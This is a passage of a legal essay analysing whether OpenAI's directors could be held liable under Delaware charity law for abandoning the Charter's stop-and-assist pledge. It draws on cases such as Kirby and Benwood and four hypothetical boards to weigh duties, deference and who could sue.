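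Fred won on every point, but the court also explained the duties that directors of a charitable corporation owe. Because the foundation had a limited charitable purpose, those in control had a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. Any action that posed "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals would be contrary to the certificate and therefore "ultra vires", meaning beyond the corporation's powers.

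The court tied the duty to the certificate. Quoting an earlier case, it held that the certificate and bylaws determine the "extent and measure" of the trust that founders place in a charity's directors. It did not mention mission statements or public commitments as a separate source of duty.

One objection is that OpenAI's purpose is too broad to require anything in particular. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) found it hard to see how a fiduciary duty to "humanity" could constrain or bind at all. Latsonas was criticizing a sentence in the Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," which Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes beside the public benefit stated in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. The Charter sentence and the certificate have very different legal standing, because a company cannot give its directors a new fiduciary duty by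 announcing one on a web page. But OpenAI's own certificate also refers to "all of humanity," so the objection applies to its directors' legal duty as well.

The best reply is that a broad purpose still rules out some reasons for acting, even if it permits most actions. The phrase "all of humanity" may not settle whether a director should release a model in March or in June, but it clearly excludes delaying or hurrying the release to raise the value of the director's own shares. A more specific text can help a court decide what the purpose calls for in a situation its drafters had considered.

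A board could also argue that honoring the pledge would breach its duty to protect the Foundation's assets. Those assets are mostly shares in the Group, and their price would probably collapse if the Group stopped competing. The Foundation also holds a warrant for more shares if the Group's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not for Private Gain warns that this could lead the Foundation to favor speed over caution. The argument is weak because a charity holds assets to pursue its goals and uses them up whenever it makes a grant. The directors would need to show that the money would do more for the mission than honoring the pledge.

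### A letter with "no legal significance"

The Kirby siblings also relied on an outside text, a 1966 letter from their father, who had run the foundation. In it he hoped that "members of our family down through the generations" would take an interest in managing the foundation. The siblings argued that Fred therefore had a duty to treat them with more consideration.

The Delaware Supreme Court did not doubt that their father meant it, but held that the letter had "no legal significance". He could have amended the corporate documents if he had wanted to guarantee places for all the Kirbys. The letter might have helped if the certificate had been ambiguous on the point, but the certificate was clear.

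This is the most direct authority against treating the OpenAI Charter as a source of duty. When OpenAI's leaders amended the certificate in 2020, they could have added the stop-and-assist clause but didn't. A lawyer for the directors would argue that the Charter is only an expression of hope published on a website.

The Charter is better evidence than the letter for two reasons, though neither makes it a governing document. First, the letter expressed one man's wishes about who should run the foundation, while the Charter was the organization's own description of how it would pursue its purpose. Second, the Kirby certificate had clear rules on choosing members, but OpenAI's certificate has no clear rule on what to do when a careful rival is about to build AGI, so an outside text could help more in OpenAI's case.

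The court also found that Fred had violated the Kirby certificate, which required at least three members at all times, by serving as the only member for eleven years. It still refused to remove him, because he had since appointed enough members and nobody had shown that the delay threatened the foundation. A timely suit to make him appoint members would have succeeded. If breaking the certificate led to no remedy, breaking a pledge outside it is unlikely to lead to one unless the claimant sues promptly and can show harm to the charity or a benefit to the directors.

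### Whether the purpose requires what OpenAI pledged

If Chan Loui is right that OpenAI's purpose is not to win the race to AGI, there must be circumstances in which OpenAI would serve its purpose better by helping somebody else, and the clause describes one. *Not for Private Gain* makes the point with suitable caution, saying that "under certain circumstances, the mission might require" OpenAI not to compete.

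The directors would answer that the clause records what other people thought in 2018. Today's directors owe their duty to the purpose, and they are entitled to a different view of how to serve it. They know far more about AI than the Charter's drafters did, and they might reasonably think that a world with several strong labs is safer than one in which the best two combine.

That answer is weaker because OpenAI has not abandoned the Charter. In October 2025 the Foundation told California's attorney general that the Group would use the Charter's principles, so a director who was on the board at the time can hardly dismiss the Charter as their predecessors' opinion.

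Even so, a more defensible reading of the pledge is that OpenAI identified a situation in which it expected competition to harm its mission. The directors would need to consider that judgment when the time came, but they could disagree with it, so the claim that the pledge states what the purpose "requires" is too strong.

### What the directors knew

Knowledge matters because the law treats an honest mistake much more leniently than a deliberate wrong. Critics can more easily show that a director knew about a pledge if it was public. An OpenAI director, for example, would find it very hard to claim never to have heard of the stop-and-assist clause.

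There is unusually good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew about its commitments. Not for Private Gain quotes Altman as saying of the Charter in 2018, "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that". According to the same letter, he later described the freedom to stop competing and assist another organization as a benefit of nonprofit control. This shows that he knew of that commitment and had some idea of its purpose.

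But a director could know about the clause without knowing that a rival has met its conditions. Those conditions are vague, and OpenAI has never appointed anyone to apply them. A director could sincerely say that no one had reported that a rival was both close to AGI and careful enough to qualify. Altman's statements also do not prove what the other directors knew, particularly those who joined in 2026.

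Critics can partly overcome this by sending every director a dated letter with forecasts, an assessment of the rival's safety practices and a request for a decision. The directors could then no longer say that the question never came up. Not for Private Gain made a start with its request in September 2026, but that request was public and general. A letter about a named rival would be much better evidence of what the directors knew.

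### Reversals without a reason

Latsonas compares OpenAI's change of structure to the behaviour of a friend, Ben, who lectures everyone for years about how eating meat endangers humanity and then orders a steak. Ben may have learned something new. But when someone has said a course of action is necessary to prevent serious harm, his friends will expect him to explain why he abandoned it, and will become suspicious if he just shrugs.

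A court might reason similarly about a board. OpenAI warned publicly that a late-stage race to AGI could leave no time for safety precautions. If it then joined such a race and its directors recorded no reason, a judge could infer that they hadn't thought about it, which would be careless, or that they had a reason they preferred not to write down, which might be disloyal. A board that had never given such a warning would be less open to either inference.

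The reason must also be connected to the purpose. When OpenAI explained its 2024 plan to end nonprofit control, it complained that its structure kept the board from directly weighing investors' interests. Not for Private Gain answered that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so helped the mission, and was only barred from putting them ahead of the mission. The same distinction would apply to the clause. Fear of angering investors is not connected to the purpose, but needing their money to make AGI safe is, although a court might want to see evidence of that need.

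Directors have no general duty to explain themselves to the public, and silence alone is not a breach. They can keep their reasons in confidential minutes and produce them if someone sues. The person suing ordinarily has to prove that the directors lacked a proper reason, which is difficult without the board's records. An attorney general can often obtain those records by subpoena, but a newspaper or an advocacy group usually can't.

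Lévesque concludes that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal form, ultimately resolve tensions between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". This may be true of the industry, but a judge would still need evidence of why the directors in a particular case decided as they did.

### The deference courts give to boards

Anyone claiming a breach must overcome a strong presumption in the directors' favor. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts do not reconsider the merits of a decision if the directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes this as deference to directors "who act loyally and carefully". Judges adopted the rule partly because they are not experts in business, and they have even less expertise in judging when a rival's language model is likely to become AGI.

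The Delaware Supreme Court extended this deference to charities, holding that courts cannot "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by those who run them. A footnote in the opinion makes the deference slightly weaker than it is for businesses. If independent directors approve a transaction that clearly threatens the charity's purpose, their approval is not binding, and the attorney general can still challenge the transaction but would have to prove the threat.

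Challenges to charity boards often fail. According to Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery*, a bishop removed from the board of the Sudan Relief Fund argued that the other directors had violated their fiduciary duties and the bylaws. After a trial in 2014, the Court of Chancery upheld his removal.

### A duty to drop the pledge

Directors might go further and argue that they had to abandon the clause. Their best authority is *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation, Inc.* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1979). George Thomas Hunter, who controlled three Coca-Cola bottling companies, created the Benwood Foundation in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 1944 and gave it much of his stock. Two of its four trustees came from the bottling companies and two from a local bank, which let the bottlers block an unwise sale of the stock while the bankers watched for waste in the companies.

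To preserve this balance after Hunter's death, the trustees signed a series of agreements that named their successors in advance. The last, in 1972, also fixed the number of trustees at four. Then the foundation sold the bottling companies to The Coca-Cola Company. Three trustees thought the agreement no longer served a purpose and voted to cancel it. The fourth refused, and died two months later. In 1977 the remaining three expanded the board to five, as the certificate allowed, and chose two new trustees.

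The court held that the agreement was unenforceable. The trustees had to use their best judgment about a vacancy "as of the time the need arises", and could not commit themselves years ahead regardless of circumstances. A lawyer appointed to defend the agreement argued that the trustees had used their judgment when they signed it, because it carried out Hunter's wishes. The court disagreed, noting that neither the certificate nor the bylaws required a balanced board and that the reason for having one no longer existed.

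This case is closer to the stop-and-assist clause than the business cases are, because it involved a charity whose leaders had limited their own discretion for what seemed like good reasons. It strongly supports a board's freedom to reconsider. If the directors come to believe that assisting a rival would harm humanity, they should not do it merely because the board once promised to. Following the pledge without thinking could be a failure of judgment.

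The decision does not help directors who simply find the pledge inconvenient. The Benwood trustees could cite a specific event that made their agreement pointless. OpenAI adopted the clause because it feared a dangerous race late in the development of AGI, and that reason would be strongest when a rival met the conditions, so the directors would need to identify something else that had changed. The court held only that the trustees were free to depart from their agreement, not that keeping to it would have breached their duty.

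OpenAI's board may already have a suitable argument for breaking the pledge to stop competing. OpenAI now defends competition as a safeguard against concentrated power, and avoiding such concentration is also one of the Charter's aims, so the board could claim that this aim now conflicts with the pledge. Critics would reply that this tension existed in 2018 and that OpenAI made the pledge anyway. The board's position would be much more convincing if it had studied how the industry had changed since then than if it relied on a general preference for competition that also suited its business.

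### When breaking the pledge also breaks the law

Directors lose this deference if they knowingly cause the corporation to break the law. In the 2006 Disney case, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a departing president's severance of roughly $130 million, but gave examples of bad faith, including intending to violate the law, acting for a purpose other than the corporation's interests, and consciously ignoring a known duty. Later that year, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the court held that bad faith of this kind breaches the duty of loyalty.

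A good motive does not excuse directors who break the law. In 2011 the Court of Chancery considered claims that the directors of Massey Energy, a mining company, had tolerated violations of safety law because compliance would reduce profits. The judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The same principle should apply to a charity whose directors break the law because they believe doing so will benefit humanity, since Delaware allows corporations to pursue only lawful purposes.

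Turning a pledge into a statutory duty would make the case against directors who broke it much simpler. If a statute required a lab to stop competing with a qualifying rival, the directors could no longer answer that they had studied the matter and thought it better to continue. A claimant would argue that the law required the lab to stop, that the directors knew this, and that they caused it to carry on, without having to prove what "benefits all of humanity" means.

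Delaware lets a corporation's certificate protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. If breaking a pledge fell into one of those last three categories, directors who would otherwise risk only criticism or a court order could have to pay damages themselves.

Delaware judges accept that a board may sometimes break a contract and pay damages if that serves the corporation better. So breaking its 2025 memorandum with California would not automatically make the Foundation's directors disloyal, although a charity that deliberately broke an agreement with its own regulator would get little sympathy. If a judge ordered the Foundation to comply, knowingly defying the order would be unlawful.

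No statute currently requires OpenAI to follow the stop-and-assist clause. SB 53 would do so only if OpenAI put the clause in the safety framework the law requires, and OpenAI could later remove it. Whether directors breached their duty would also depend on what they knew. If they honestly relied on a competent lawyer's advice that the clause's conditions had not been met, they would probably not be acting in bad faith, even if the lawyer was wrong. Such advice would be easy to get because the clause is so vague.

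### Four boards

Suppose four charities each control an AI company, and each has OpenAI's certificate and Charter. In every case, a rival clearly meets the conditions of the stop-and-assist clause. All four companies keep racing, even though each board could lawfully make its company slow down unilaterally, so antitrust law is no excuse.

| What the board does | Main claim against the directors | Likely result | Role of the pledge |
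|---|---|---|---|
| Never discusses the clause | Carelessness, or bad faith if they avoided the subject deliberately | Uncertain | Shows that they had a decision to make |
| Studies the clause and declines | The decision threatens the charity's purpose | The directors win | Identifies the question they had to consider |
| Declines in order to protect its members' own shares | Disloyalty | The directors lose if someone proves the motive | Minor, since the motive is wrong with or without a pledge |
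| Publicly claims to comply while not doing so | Knowingly causing the lab to deceive the public illegally | The directors lose if they knew | The subject of the false claim |

If a board never discusses whether to keep the pledge, it has made no decision, so a court has no business judgment to respect. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) that the business judgment rule does not protect directors who fail to act without consciously deciding not to. But the claimant still has to show gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary oversight. The pledge helps the claimant most in this case, because directors would struggle to defend overlooking the one situation in which the lab had publicly promised to stop.

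Liability would depend on why the directors were silent. If management never told them about the rival, they might not be liable, though a court could ask why a board responsible for AGI had no system for learning about rivals. If the chair kept the subject off the agenda to avoid creating a record, that looks like consciously ignoring a duty, which is bad faith. A judge would probably be more willing to order this board to consider the clause than to order it to carry out the clause.

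**The board that studies it and declines.** This board appoints a committee of directors who have no role in the company and own none of its shares. The committee hires its own lawyer and asks outside researchers about the rival's safety practices. After six weeks it concludes that the rival is careful, but that helping it would leave one company in control of AGI. It writes down its reasons, including why it disagrees with the view its predecessors took in 2018.

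These directors would almost certainly win, even if most AI safety researchers thought they were wrong. An attorney general would have to prove that continuing to race clearly threatened the charity's purpose, and the committee's report would be strong evidence that informed people could disagree about that. OpenAI would find this process harder to follow than the hypothetical board does, because its two boards overlap so heavily that its committee could have only two members. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

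Suppose that seven of this board's eleven directors each own $50 million of stock. An email shows that they voted to keep racing because they expected the share price to halve if the company stopped, which would have cost each of them $25 million. They were disloyal because they acted for a purpose other than the charity's, even if the charity lost nothing. The Delaware Supreme Court noted in the Kirby case that a fiduciary can be disloyal by profiting from the position even if the corporation is no worse off.

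Few directors would send such an email. If a claimant could prove only that the directors owned the shares, the best guide would be the Kirby case, in which Delaware's attorney general challenged a stock deal. The foundation had swapped its shares in Alleghany, a company Fred Kirby chaired, for shares in American Express. All four directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock, so the court treated them as having a conflict and required proof that both the process and the price were entirely fair to the foundation. The court upheld the deal because the foundation had to sell and got a better price than it could have expected elsewhere.

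Directors with shares in an AI company would face the same burden of proof but find it much harder to meet. A judge can compare the price paid for stock with its market price, but a decision to keep racing toward AGI has no market price. If the directors argued that their interests matched the charity's because it also owned shares, that would be true of its financial interests but not necessarily of its purpose.

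Sitting on both boards can create a conflict even for directors who own no shares. In the Kirby decision, the court thought that Fred's seat on Alleghany's board could have given him a motive to favor that company. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the overlap between OpenAI's boards "a structural conflict of interest", and the decision gives that description some legal support. Business ties can also matter. *Not for Private Gain* notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The overlap and the business ties could lead a court to examine the directors' reasons more closely, though they don't show that any director has acted disloyally.

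A board might decide to keep racing but approve an annual report stating that the lab "has stopped competing and is assisting" the rival. Its reasons for racing may be as good as those of the board that studied the clause, and it would probably have been safe if it had announced its decision openly. By lying, it would cause the lab to break consumer protection law, and probably SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Directors who knew the report was false can't claim the protection of the business judgment rule.

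The false report also weakens any defense of the original decision, because it suggests that the directors doubted their own reasons. Any penalties the lab has to pay would be a measurable loss that it could seek to recover from them. In the Kirby case, the siblings accused Fred of falsifying the minutes of a meeting. The court rejected the claim because they had not shown that anyone was or could have been deceived, but it accepted that falsifying minutes might sometimes breach a duty of candor. The claim would be much stronger if directors had made a false report to the public.

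A claimant would still have to prove what the directors themselves knew. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards. The state's suit is against the Foundation and the Group, not their directors. An engineer's knowledge might help prove a case against the company, but it would not show that a director was disloyal unless someone had told the board.

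### Who could sue

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the most likely claimants. A director of the Foundation could probably sue too, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed even the ousted Kirby siblings to seek a review of Fred Kirby's conduct. Former members generally cannot sue in the charity's name, as Musk found, and neither can the public. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI’s Social Purpose?* (2024) warns that state attorneys general are "too busy and understaffed" to police nonprofits. Delaware's own attorney general argued similarly in the Kirby case that a charity's beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law makes this the attorney general's responsibility. It also held that courts can remove a disloyal director of a charity, which may be a more useful remedy than damages when the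 harm is to humanity rather than to the charity's finances.
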